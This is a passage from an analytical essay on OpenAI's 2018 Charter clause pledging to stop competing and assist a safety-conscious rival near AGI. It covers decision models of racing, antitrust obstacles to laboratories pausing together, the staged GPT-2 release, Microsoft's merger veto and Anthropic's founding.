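1 − 0.4³ = 0.936.

If they are also equally fast, each has a third of that chance, or about 31 percent, of being first. Both rivals therefore meet the trigger if "success" means building AGI (60 percent), but not if it means winning the race (31 percent). The chance that one of the rivals beats OpenAI is 62 percent. The laboratories' results are probably correlated, since they use similar methods. In the extreme case where they all succeed or all fail together, each has a 20 percent chance of being first, and the chance that a rival beats OpenAI falls to 40 percent. OpenAI wrote of "a project", in the singular, and did not indicate whether to add the rivals' chances together.

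If OpenAI decides it must step aside anyway, it has no rule for choosing between the two qualifying rivals. Helping one would put OpenAI in competition with the other. Helping both, for example by giving each its safety research, would leave the two still racing. If all three laboratories had made the same pledge, and read it as applying until they had built AGI themselves, each would have to stop and assist the other two, which would leave no active project to assist.

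The clause still has some value, and it works best in a race with one obvious leader. If a single careful project were plainly years ahead, OpenAI's duty would be clear enough, and people in 2018 could reasonably have considered DeepMind a candidate for that position.

### Leading and stepping aside

In the section immediately below the clause, on technical leadership, OpenAI wrote that to be effective it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", and that policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient. This is in direct tension with the clause, because a laboratory that stops competing will soon leave the cutting edge and, by OpenAI's own account, be less able to influence AGI's impact on society. OpenAI's leaders could sincerely conclude that continuing to compete was more responsible than stepping aside.

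Staying at the front also takes money and people. In the Charter, OpenAI anticipated "needing to marshal substantial resources", and it was already working to raise them. On 23 April 2018, Zilis told Musk by email that OpenAI wanted to move ahead within four to six weeks with a first round of fundraising, selling equity with a fixed maximum return. Investors and ambitious researchers are more likely to join a laboratory that intends to win than one that may stop competing and assist a competitor, and once they have joined, they have reasons to oppose stopping.

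Musk shows that a person can accept the clause and still think like a competitor. In December 2018, eight months after he had found the Charter fine, he put the probability of OpenAI being relevant next to DeepMind and Google, without a dramatic change, at "0%. Not 1%." His remedy was "billions per year immediately or forget it" rather than assistance to DeepMind. This advice did not contradict the pledge, since he was no longer on the board and DeepMind's large lead over OpenAI did not mean it was close to AGI, but it is a good indication of how people act when they think they are losing.

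A decent counterargument is that OpenAI had to be good at racing for its promise to stop to be worth anything. A laboratory far behind the leaders has little to offer them, and its withdrawal would do little to ease the race. If OpenAI was at the cutting edge, its engineers and computers would be useful to the leaders, its withdrawal would remove a serious competitor, and it could better judge how close anyone was to AGI. But the pledge is most valuable when OpenAI is a strong second with a real chance of winning, which is also when OpenAI would give up the most by keeping it.

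The mission statement at the top of the Charter is more helpful to the clause. OpenAI wrote that it would try to build AGI itself but would "also consider our mission fulfilled if our work aids others" in achieving safe and beneficial AGI. A board that handed the company's work to a careful rival could therefore say that it had succeeded. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team with this attitude has very low enmity and so has less reason to take risks. The statement also gave Amodei, or anyone else who wanted OpenAI to stop, a better argument than self-sacrifice. But it only permits OpenAI to step aside, and OpenAI could also claim to be aiding others by publishing a useful paper.

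The Charter's forecast about publishing could both help and hinder the stop-and-assist clause. In 2018 OpenAI published most of its AI research, but it expected safety and security concerns to reduce this in future, while sharing research on safety, policy and standards became more important. Sharing that research would give other laboratories some modest assistance before the clause was triggered. There may be excellent reasons not to publish instructions for building a dangerous system, but secrecy would make it harder to tell when the clause applied. If OpenAI and its rivals all published less about capabilities, OpenAI would know less about how close they were, and outsiders would know less about whether OpenAI was ahead or behind.

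OpenAI also promised to avoid enabling uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power", which fits its founders' earlier worry about an AGI dictatorship. If the two strongest laboratories joined forces, they would face less competition and their leaders would have more power. Perhaps the requirement that the rival be value-aligned prevents this problem. If so, the protection depends heavily on a term the Charter does not define.

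### Beside principle 5

The stop-and-assist clause is far more precise than Asilomar's race-avoidance principle. It commits one named organisation, OpenAI, to two actions if a certain event occurs, and gives an example of that event with a probability and a time period. Someone could in principle catch OpenAI breaking it. If a careful rival gave convincing evidence that it would probably have AGI within 18 months, and OpenAI was plainly behind and responded by buying more chips, most readers of the Charter would call that a breach. It is hard to construct an equally clear breach of principle 5.

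The stop-and-assist clause is narrower than principle 5 because it is more precise. It applies only if a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, whereas principle 5 applies at all times to every laboratory, whether or not its rivals are careful. The Charter also uses principle 5's phrase "actively cooperate", but there OpenAI promised to cooperate with research and policy institutions on AGI's global challenges, and did not mention corner-cutting.

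If a laboratory shortens its testing because a competitor is about to launch, principle 5 at least gives grounds to ask whether it has cut a corner. The stop-and-assist clause does not apply to such a case, because no one is close to AGI. OpenAI could have halved its testing time every year without violating the clause, as long as no qualifying rival came close to building AGI.

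## What the two promises took for granted

A laboratory could sincerely intend to keep either promise and still find that it was unable to, or that keeping it would do harm. Both promises relied on assumptions that their drafters did not spell out. OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause works as intended only if:

- few laboratories are in the race
- one of them is visibly ahead
- AGI is a finish line that people can recognise before anyone crosses it
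- a laboratory can tell whether its rival is careful
- it has help to give that the rival can use and will accept
- companies rather than governments make the decision
- the law permits it

The Asilomar race-avoidance principle is only about safety standards, so it does not need a leader or a finish line. But teams that want to follow it still have to judge each other's safety work, be free to make their own decisions and stay within the law.

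### When stepping aside is the better choice

Suppose a laboratory has one rival. It values AGI that it builds itself at 100, AGI that the rival builds at 80, and a disaster at 0. It expects to win half the time. If both race, it puts the chance of disaster at 0.3. If it stops, the rival can take its time, and the chance falls to 0.1. The numbers are invented, but they show what the decision depends on:

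Racing: 0.7 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 80) = 0.7 × 90 = 63

Stopping: 0.9 × 80 = 72

The laboratory should stop even if it is certain to win, because racing would then be worth only 0.7 × 100 = 70. When a laboratory thinks this well of its rival, reducing the risk matters more than winning.

The figure of 80 is the laboratory's answer to the question of how "value-aligned" its rival is. Call it *v*. Stopping is better when

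0.9*v* > 0.7 × (50 + 0.5*v*),

which comes to *v* > 63.6. A laboratory that puts *v* at 70 should stop, and one that puts it at 60 should race. Nobody can measure *v* to within ten points. OpenAI's founders, who feared that Hassabis might create an AGI dictatorship, would have given DeepMind a very low number in 2017. At *v* = 0, stopping is worth nothing and racing is worth 35.

Doubt about the rival weakens the case for stopping, just as a low opinion of it does. If the rival's AGI would be worth 80 when the rival is what it seems and nothing otherwise, the laboratory should stop only if it is at least about 80 percent sure of the rival. At middling values of *v*, the decision also depends on who is ahead. When *v* is 50, the laboratory should stop only if its own chance of winning is below about 29 percent.

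Now suppose a third laboratory keeps racing whatever happens, so the first laboratory's withdrawal lowers the risk only from 0.3 to 0.28. If the third laboratory's AGI would also be worth 80, stopping is worth 0.72 × 80 = 57.6. Racing is still worth 63 if the first laboratory wins half the time, and about 61 if it wins a third of the time, so the first laboratory should race in either case. Stopping would beat 63 only if the withdrawal lowered the risk to about 0.21.

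This is a good argument for the second half of OpenAI's pledge, the promise to assist. Suppose the third laboratory's AGI would be worth only 40, and each of the three laboratories has a one-in-three chance of winning. Racing is then worth about 51 to the first laboratory. Stopping without helping is worth about 43 if the other two are evenly matched. Stopping becomes the better choice again if the first laboratory's help raises the better rival's chance of winning from 50 percent to at least 79 percent, which would take a lot of help.

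A laboratory that makes this calculation itself can choose numbers that let it keep going. Promising in advance is one way to guard against that, but the Charter did not specify the most important number.

### Few laboratories, a leader and a finish line

The assumption that there would be few laboratories has aged badly. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. None of them is Chinese, although Hua and Belfield had already observed in 2021 that many leading AI companies were in the United States or China. In a 2026 essay, Anthropic wrote that a meaningful pause would need well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions. One laboratory pausing alone "would change who the front-runner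 is", but would not create the wider deliberation that Anthropic thought was missing, according to Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

A visible leader makes the clause easier to apply, but may also make it less necessary. Askell and colleagues argue that cooperation is harder when the front-runners are close, because each has more to gain by cheating on a careful rival and so trusts the other less. They also cite research on long-running technology races suggesting that the further ahead a leader is, the less reason it has to trade safety for speed. A laboratory that is far ahead can therefore be careful whether or not the runner-up withdraws. Askell and colleagues quote OpenAI's clause as an example of what companies might do about a close race. The runner-up's withdrawal would do the most good in such a race, but that is also when the clause's wording is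 least clear.

Askell and colleagues call the case for a definite endpoint to the AI race speculative. Companies might instead keep trying to stay ahead of each other indefinitely, with no single system deciding the winner. OpenAI's commitment to "stop competing" would then have no natural end, and the Charter has no provision for when OpenAI could start competing again.

Both promises also assume that being first is valuable. Askell and colleagues accept that this may be wrong, since companies that enter a market late can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If late entrants do well in AI, companies have less reason to cut corners and less need for either promise. At the other extreme, a sudden leap could put one company the equivalent of many years ahead. Customers and courts usually punish unsafe products after the fact, so they would then be too slow to help, and promises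 made beforehand would matter much more.

### Judging a rival and helping it

Askell and colleagues warn that the safety of an AI system may be extremely difficult to measure even for people who understand the technical details. A company may be overconfident about its own system and cut corners without meaning to. Since even the company's own engineers can misjudge how safe the system is, a competitor has little hope of judging it accurately from outside.

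Laboratories have made some progress on this. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's models, in what they called a first-of-its-kind exercise. But they tested only publicly released models, which Felstead considers a shortcoming. It is a serious one for the clause, because OpenAI would have to judge a system that its rival had not finished building.

Bias is also a problem. Felstead points out in his 2026 article that each laboratory may believe it is more careful than its competitors, and so conclude that it should keep going. Each would then give itself 100 and everyone else less than 64.

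A laboratory could fairly easily lend computing power for safety tests, report its own accidents and near misses, share methods for keeping models under control, or try to break the rival's model before release. Researchers are harder to transfer, since they can resign rather than work for a former competitor. Help with building the system itself could bring AGI closer without making it safer. The risk of 0.1 in the calculation depends on the leader spending its extra time on safety.

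OpenAI's promise to start assisting a leading rival also assumed that the rival would accept the help. The rival might refuse if it worried about leaks, expected to lose time absorbing new staff, or suspected that OpenAI would ask for a share of control.

### Cooperating without leaving the race

The cooperation that Askell and colleagues describe is less drastic than stepping aside, because developers go on competing while they keep up their safety work. Whether it pays depends on the same comparison as in the Stag Hunt described earlier. In general form, a developer that puts the chance of its rival being careful at *p* should be careful itself if

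*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Here *a* is a developer's payoff if both it and its rival are careful, *b* if it is careful and the rival hurries, *c* if it hurries and the rival is careful, and *d* if both hurry. Five changes make cooperation more likely: more trust (a higher *p*), a larger shared gain from being careful (a higher *a*), a smaller loss when only the rival hurries (a higher *b*), a smaller gain from hurrying when the rival is careful (a lower *c*), and a worse result when both hurry (a lower *d*). In the Stag Hunt, raising *b* from 1 to 1.5 lowers the *p* a developer needs to cooperate from one half to one third, so protecting careful developers from careless ones can partly make up for a lack of trust.

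In its 2019 summary of the argument, OpenAI gave examples from other industries. When the European Union required lead-free solder in electronics, manufacturers that complied had little to fear from competitors that did not, because those competitors could not sell there. A company that ignores the USB standard gains nothing, because its connectors will not fit most devices. AI had no such rule or standard in 2019. A model released without half its safety tests still works, at least at first, and customers may not notice the difference.

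Askell and colleagues recommended correcting false beliefs about AI's risks and about how far companies' interests conflict, doing joint safety research, opening AI development to more oversight, and rewarding companies that meet high standards. These steps fit the race-avoidance principle well and give it some of the practical content it lacked. A company could also start on them without waiting for anyone to come close to AGI.

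Neither promise came with a penalty. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses a mathematical model to examine what difference a penalty makes. In the model, two developers race for a large prize. Being careful costs money and is slower. A careless developer moves *s* times as fast, but if it wins, it loses everything with probability *r*. When *r* is between 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*), the developers would do better if both were careful, but each has an incentive to be careless. When *s* is 1.5, that range is about 33 to 78 percent.

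Han and colleagues then let a simulated population of 100 developers copy whichever strategies did well. Before each race, two developers could pledge to be careful. The pledge took effect only if both made it, and if one then broke it, the other could punish it by slowing it down. In the lower part of the problem range, the most successful strategy was to pledge, be careful with anyone who also pledged, rush against everyone else and punish pledge-breakers. Developers that were careful without any pledge became dominant only at higher levels of risk. Pledge-breakers could survive when punishment slowed them and the punisher equally.

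OpenAI's clause was a one-sided pledge. Rivals did not have to match it and could not punish OpenAI for breaking it. The model gives a reason to doubt that such pledges will spread when carelessness is only moderately risky, but it is weak evidence. The developers in the model pledge to be careful while racing, which is closer to Asilomar principle 5 than to stepping aside, as OpenAI promised. A disaster in the model also harms only the careless developer, and including harm to the public would favour caution more often.

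Penalties usually involve governments. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the American nuclear industry set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Askell and colleagues consider it more successful than the chemical industry's equivalent, and suggest this may be because a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, can monitor the programme and impose real sanctions. They also expect problems if governments act alone, because AI companies can move abroad and countries may compete to attract them with lax rules. Still, a government backed their best example of companies policing one another, and neither AI promise had such backing.

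### Stopping alone and stopping together

Antitrust law forbids competitors from restricting competition through agreements or mergers. Askell and colleagues wanted developers to cooperate on safety, but a court might treat some kinds of cooperation as a cartel.

A company that withdraws from the race on its own has little to fear from competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute, covers only contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade, all of which require an agreement. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also applies only to agreements or coordination between independent organisations. OpenAI could slow its work, move research staff to safety or let them go without breaching either rule, provided it decided alone. Hua and Belfield warn that even telling the leader when and how it planned to withdraw could turn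 OpenAI's decision into coordination.

Publishing the clause was probably safe for the same reason. But if rivals had published matching clauses, European regulators could have treated the announcements as a way of reaching an understanding. Hua and Belfield cite an investigation of container shipping companies, in which the European Commission took the preliminary view that publicly announcing future price rises broke the law, despite finding no direct contact between the companies. They therefore advise OpenAI not to contact competitors about adopting the clause. This advice is awkward for a laboratory hoping to end a race, because an understanding among several laboratories would do much more good than a pledge by one. Under European law, such an understanding could be a breach as soon as the companies reached it, even if no one came close to AGI, and fines can reach 10 percent of worldwide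 turnover.

The promise to assist is harder to keep lawfully than the promise to stop. In his 2025 paper, Felstead argues that if OpenAI had promised only to stop competing, it could have acted alone. Assistance presumably needs the rival's consent, and OpenAI wrote of "case-by-case agreements". A court might see such a deal as an agreement between competitors to limit the supply of a product. Felstead says only that the clause could raise antitrust issues, and notes that it may never apply.

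European law allows a good deal of joint research, but the timing of OpenAI's promised cooperation would count against it. According to Hua and Belfield, regulators are most likely to object when each company could have built the product alone, both are near to launching it and their remaining competitors are weak. The Charter's example of a triggering condition, a better-than-even chance of success within two years, is close to that situation. Hua and Belfield recommend cooperating as early as possible, but OpenAI promised to begin when the race was nearly over.

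OpenAI and its rival could ask for an exemption, but they would have to prove that their deal brought real benefits, that consumers got a fair share of them, that no less restrictive arrangement would do and that enough competition remained. To show the benefits, they would need evidence that racing makes AI less safe, while competition authorities generally assume that rivalry improves products. On the third requirement, a regulator might reply that audits would be enough. The last requirement creates what Hua and Belfield call a catch-22, because a deal that preserves more competition is more likely to be legal but does less to slow the race. They suggest aiming for a deal that slows the race noticeably but leaves some viable competitors. They also prefer moving a laboratory's staff to safety research over closing its AI work.

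An agreement between laboratories to pause is riskier still in the United States. Judges weigh the benefits and harms of most deals between competitors under the "rule of reason", but they usually condemn agreements to restrict output "per se", without considering any justification. Felstead's 2026 article applies this to a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities pauses work on it, and other developers pause similar work. There is little legal risk if each developer decides for itself, but if they sign a contract, a court could condemn it per se. An arrangement in which each developer hires the same outside auditor is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.

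Pleading safety may not help. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, a 1978 case, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI developers, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who were not their customers. A company would still risk years of litigation and triple damages. He also notes that the commitments, notifications, checks and penalties that make a pause more likely to work are good evidence of an illegal agreement. Han and colleagues' most successful strategy, which relies on mutual pledges and punishments, would leave this kind of evidence.

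### Mergers and sensitive information

Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits anticompetitive mergers in the United States, and the European Union has its own system of merger approval, which Hua and Belfield mention but do not analyse. A merger between two of the strongest laboratories would permanently remove a competitor, whereas a pause can end. But Article 101 does not apply within a single corporate group, so once the authorities had approved the merger, the two research teams could coordinate freely. In 2019 Altman described OpenAI as "willing to merge". A merger would be legally simpler than a long partnership between competitors, but OpenAI could not count on regulators to allow it.

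Competitors can also collude by sharing information, even without a signed agreement. Exchanging future prices, product plans or customer details can make this easier. In a 2025 paper, Felstead considers most safety cooperation, such as reporting incidents or testing each other's models, unlikely to raise serious concerns. The risk comes from sensitive information disclosed along with it, such as a planned release date, or a rival's strategy revealed through access to an unreleased model.

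This makes the triggering condition itself a legal problem. To decide whether a rival has a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years, OpenAI would want to know how the rival's newest models perform, how much computing power it has ordered and when it plans to launch. Competitors are not supposed to tell each other these things. An independent auditor could look at both companies' plans and report only whether the condition had been met, but OpenAI made no such arrangement in the Charter.

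### Proposed remedies

Felstead's 2025 paper sets out several ways American authorities could make safety cooperation less risky. Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, which has courts judge joint research under the rule of reason and, for companies that notify the government, limits damages to the actual loss rather than triple that amount. The act does not protect agreements to restrict output, so he suggests an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, last a limited time and are open to review.

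Congress could also copy a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks without breaching antitrust law. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for exchanging "information or assistance" about the risks of frontier models. This exemption might cover much of the safety help that OpenAI promised a rival, but it would hardly cover the promise to stop competing.

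The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act without Congress by including a safe harbour for safety research in new guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They withdrew the old guidelines in December 2024. By June 2026 the agencies had opened a public inquiry into new guidance, and several submissions asked for protection for AI safety work. The old safe harbours would not have helped the biggest laboratories much, since they covered groups with at most 20 percent of a market, or research that at least three independent rivals could match. A company can also ask the Justice Department how it would respond to a planned collaboration. But guidance does not bind private plaintiffs, who bring most American antitrust cases.

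The most straightforward remedy would be a law requiring developers to stop when their models reach specified danger levels, because companies that stop to obey a law are not conspiring with each other. It would also mean giving up the assumption that companies decide whether to stop.

The legal risk became concrete in the autumn of 2026. After leading laboratories publicly supported slowing down together, AI users in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, accusing them of illegally agreeing to "pace the frontier", according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. The plaintiffs argue that a slowdown could harm paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The lawsuit does not prove there was an agreement, but it is the kind of case Felstead had expected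 to worry the companies' lawyers.

The companies' request for an antitrust exemption met with hostility. On 15 September, the week after Anthropic's chief executive had called for antitrust permission to coordinate, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that wanted both new regulations and antitrust exemptions. He was giving his personal opinion and noted that President Trump would set federal AI policy (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). By October the companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, and the administration had dismissed the idea as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request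 "a ruse" and proposed another structure for safety talks.

The critics have a point, because a broad exemption could protect ordinary collusion as well as safety work. Felstead himself opposes a general exemption and wants a narrow one with conditions. That exemption would have settled whether OpenAI could lawfully keep its promise only if it covered a permanent withdrawal and a merger as well as a temporary pause.

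## The first tests: GPT-2, Microsoft and the founding of Anthropic, 2019 to 2021

No laboratory came close to AGI between 2019 and 2021, so OpenAI never had to decide whether to stop competing and assist a rival. The Charter still faced much smaller tests that required real choices. It came up first over the release of GPT-2 and then in negotiations with Microsoft. Dario Amodei, who had pushed hardest for the stop-and-assist clause, then left to start a competitor, Anthropic.

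### GPT-2 and the 264-day wait

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs on almost any subject, and people worried that someone would use it to mass-produce fake news. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that OpenAI would not release the trained model because of concerns about malicious use. OpenAI released a much smaller model instead, as "an experiment in responsible disclosure".

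The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. OpenAI released a version with 124 million parameters in February, one with 355 million in May and one with 774 million in August. It released the full model on 5 November, according to Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019), so it had withheld that model for 264 days. At first it also withheld the training code and training text.

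Developers release a model in stages to see what people do with a weak version before giving them a stronger one. OpenAI used the time between releases to work with outside researchers. A group at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the models' writing out of 10, and the average scores were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.91 for the full model. The full model's text was therefore only slightly more convincing than that of the version before it. When OpenAI released the full model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

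In the February announcement, OpenAI cited the Charter's forecast that it would publish less for safety and security reasons, not the stop-and-assist clause. Because this was only a forecast, OpenAI could have released the whole of GPT-2 in February and still kept to the Charter.

The Charter may still have influenced the decision. The journalist Karen Hao reported in *The messy, secretive reality behind OpenAI's bid to save the world* (2020) that staff had debated the release at length and agreed that, even if holding GPT-2 back was slight overkill, it would set a precedent for more dangerous research, which the Charter had led them to expect. Jack Clark, the policy director, similarly told MIT Technology Review in August 2019 that if people ever built AGI, they would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. But concern about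 fake news was a good reason to delay even without the Charter.

Some other developers followed OpenAI's example. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, decided not to release the large GPT-2, and researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI held back the large versions of a similar model called Grover, according to the timeline OpenAI published in August. No contract required this, and no one threatened a penalty. Joshua Greene had hoped the Asilomar principles would encourage this kind of behaviour, though the developers may have been thinking of OpenAI's example rather than the principles.

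But OpenAI could not control who had the technology. By August it knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model, some of which also chose a staged release, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*. That month two graduate students at Brown University replicated it without any background in language modelling. Other developers had released larger models by November, but OpenAI kept to its timetable because it wanted to give the field a complete example of a staged release. Its decision not to hurry counts slightly in its favour.

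OpenAI gave up little by waiting, however. It had no product that depended on GPT-2, and it delayed only publication while it continued to build larger models. In May 2020 it described GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. Keeping a model private can also help a laboratory stay ahead of its competitors, so in this case caution was also in OpenAI's interest. A decision in which the two conflicted would have tested the Charter better.

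Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, applauded the gradual release at the time but told MIT Technology Review that he questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, largely agreed in April 2026, writing in *Our principles* that the worry about GPT-2 was "obviously in retrospect" misplaced. He added that it had led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment, its strategy of releasing increasingly capable systems and learning from how people use them. He considers this one of the most important things the company has figured out.

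Altman is probably right about GPT-2 itself, which did little known harm after its release. But OpenAI could not have been sure of that in February 2019, and nine months was not a long time to spend finding out. Clark had intended the episode as a precedent for holding models back, but Altman took it as a reason to keep releasing them.

### Scripture and salaries

Hao spent three days at OpenAI's office for her 2020 article and carried out nearly three dozen interviews with employees, former employees and others who knew the company. Brockman recited parts of the Charter to her over lunch. He said he knew the lines because he had spent so much time getting them exactly right, which suggests he helped draft it.

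Managers also used the Charter to judge staff. Hao reported that OpenAI's expectations for each level of its pay scale covered the Charter as well as engineering and research skill. Employees at a lower level had to understand and internalise it. More senior employees had to make sure that their team's projects were consistent with it, and the most senior were responsible for upholding it and holding colleagues to it.

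That is more than most companies do with a mission statement, and it gave employees a reason to learn the Charter and a respectable way to object to a project. It is much less clear what "consistent with the Charter" required of them. An engineer who wanted to train a larger model could cite the line about being on the cutting edge of AI capabilities, a colleague who wanted to wait could cite the section on long-term safety, and both could expect a good review.

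Hao concluded that there was a "misalignment" between what OpenAI said publicly and how it operated, and that competitiveness and the need for money were eroding its founding ideals. Many of her sources were anonymous because they feared retaliation or lacked permission to speak, so readers cannot check how representative they were. The Next Web's summary of the article compared the Charter to a religious text that people can twist to fit a new narrative, in this case the need to raise revenue.

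Hao took the argument further in her book *Empire of AI* (2025). She thinks OpenAI's mission may have begun as sincere idealism but became a very effective way to gather talent and money, partly because its terms are so vague that the company's leaders can reinterpret them whenever their plans change. The wording is indeed vague, but not everyone at OpenAI treated the Charter as flexible. During the negotiations with Microsoft, Amodei treated one sentence of it almost as a contract term.

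### Microsoft's veto

In March 2019 Altman announced a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, that could take outside investment. That July Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion, with an option for a second billion. In return Microsoft got exclusive rights to supply OpenAI's cloud computing and a commercial licence to its technology, according to the technology news site GeekWire, which drew on filings from Musk's lawsuit. The companies did not disclose the exact terms at the time, and Fortune (2019) reported that the deal puzzled some observers.

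During the negotiations, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands, with preserving the "merge-and-assist" clause first, according to the New Yorker investigation by Farrow and Marantz. Altman agreed to that demand. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei discovered a new provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. He confronted Altman, who denied the provision existed. Amodei then read it aloud and made another colleague confirm to Altman that it was there. Altman says he does not remember this, according to the passages that thezvi quotes.

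Amodei now runs Anthropic, which competes directly with OpenAI, so he benefits from a story in which Altman breaks a promise and then denies it. Farrow and Marantz present the remark about 80 percent as a recollection, so Amodei may have chosen those words after the two men became rivals. The evidence for the confrontation is therefore only moderately strong.

The evidence for the provision is much better because it does not depend on Amodei. According to an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 described by GeekWire, Microsoft's investment came with approval rights over "Major Decisions", which included changes to the company's structure, distributions to partners, and any merger or dissolution. These decisions needed the consent of a majority of the limited partners (the outside investors). Votes were weighted by the money each had contributed, and Microsoft had contributed 85 percent.

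If Microsoft's $1 billion was 85 percent of the total, the other limited partners had put in about $176 million and would have had to add more than $820 million to outvote Microsoft. This gave Microsoft an effective veto, which mattered in 2025, when OpenAI needed its approval to convert the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation.

Microsoft's veto on mergers did not by itself cancel OpenAI's duty to assist a rival. The clause does not mention merging, and several of the options that Hua and Belfield later listed are not among the decisions GeekWire names. OpenAI could have stopped training new models, moved its researchers to safety work or shared its safety methods with the rival without asking Microsoft's permission. Investors had also accepted in the 2019 company agreement that OpenAI's duty to the Charter came before profit.

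But the veto covered mergers, the most complete form of help and the one that OpenAI's leaders had in mind. Amodei called the clause "merge and assist", and Altman had written of merging in his draft announcement that March. Three months later, OpenAI could no longer merge without Microsoft's approval. A joint venture might have needed approval too, if it changed OpenAI's structure. Giving the rival a finished model, or running the rival's experiments on OpenAI's computers, might have conflicted with Microsoft's licence and its exclusive cloud contract.

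Microsoft could have consented to a merger, but it is very hard to imagine its chief executive, Satya Nadella, approving a plan to give OpenAI to Google a few years after investing in it. The most likely beneficiary in 2019 was DeepMind, which Google owned, and Microsoft was investing partly to catch up with Google. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to Nadella and Bill Gates that June that he had become "very, very worried" when he examined the gaps between the two companies' ability to train models. Nadella forwarded the email to his finance chief, Amy Hood, as a good explanation of why he wanted the deal.

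Microsoft had a financial reason to object even if OpenAI stopped competing without a merger. OpenAI had capped investors' returns to protect its mission, but Hood wrote that the cap was so high that she was not sure it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She expected Microsoft to profit mainly from cloud computing revenue if OpenAI succeeded, and OpenAI would buy much less computing if it stood aside for a competitor. Microsoft's veto gave it no right to forbid this, but OpenAI would have been asking Microsoft for its next billion dollars just after disappointing it.

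"Eighty per cent" makes more sense as Amodei's estimate of how much the clause mattered to him than as a measurement, since the provision did not touch most of the Charter's text, including the definition of AGI, the promise of broadly distributed benefits and the plan to stay on the cutting edge. Hardly any organisation had promised to give up a race to a competitor, whereas many could promise to benefit humanity. Amodei could also reasonably feel betrayed by Altman, who had agreed to preserve the clause and then, on Amodei's account, let a contract that weakened it go forward.

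The board does not seem to have defended the clause either. Holden Karnofsky, a director and Amodei's brother-in-law, objected to the new corporate structure, but on the grounds that it severely undervalued the nonprofit. Farrow and Marantz cite notes from the time that record him voting against it, while OpenAI says he abstained and has produced minutes to that effect.

OpenAI's leaders could cite the Charter in support of taking the money. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) quoted the statement that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" just before explaining the 2019 restructuring. OpenAI did need far more computing power than donations had paid for, so the argument was not a pretext. But when its plan to stay in front conflicted with its promise to step aside, OpenAI raised the money and gave its investor a veto. The Charter had enough authority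 for Amodei to get an assurance from Altman, but the contract still included the veto.

### Another laboratory

Relations between Altman and Amodei got worse. Some months after the Microsoft deal, according to Amodei's notes, Altman summoned him and his sister Daniela, who worked on safety and policy, and told them he had it "on good authority" from a senior executive that they were plotting a coup. Daniela fetched the executive, who denied having said so. Altman then denied making the claim. Altman recalls accusing them only of "political behavior". Amodei wrote in his notes that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself".

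The Amodeis and several colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic, a new competitor, in 2021. Its early staff and investors included people who had thought more than most about the dangers of an AI race. Clark, who had presented the Charter to Congress, co-founded the company, and Amanda Askell, lead author on OpenAI's 2019 paper on cooperation between developers, joined it. In May 2021 Anthropic announced that it had raised $124 million in a round led by Jaan Tallinn, the co-founder of the Future of Life Institute who had taken part in the Tokyo workshop on avoiding an AI race. Eric Schmidt, who had been at Asilomar, also invested.

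In a November 2024 conversation with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei said it was false that he had left OpenAI because of the Microsoft deal, although he acknowledged that there had been a lot of discussion about how to do the deal. He also denied leaving because he opposed selling AI, and pointed out that he had helped build GPT-3 and bring it to market. He said that he and his colleagues had their own view of how to develop AI carefully and earn people's trust. He thought it was unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people he trusted and carry out his own. If Anthropic did this well, he argued, other companies would have to copy it, which he called a "race to the top".

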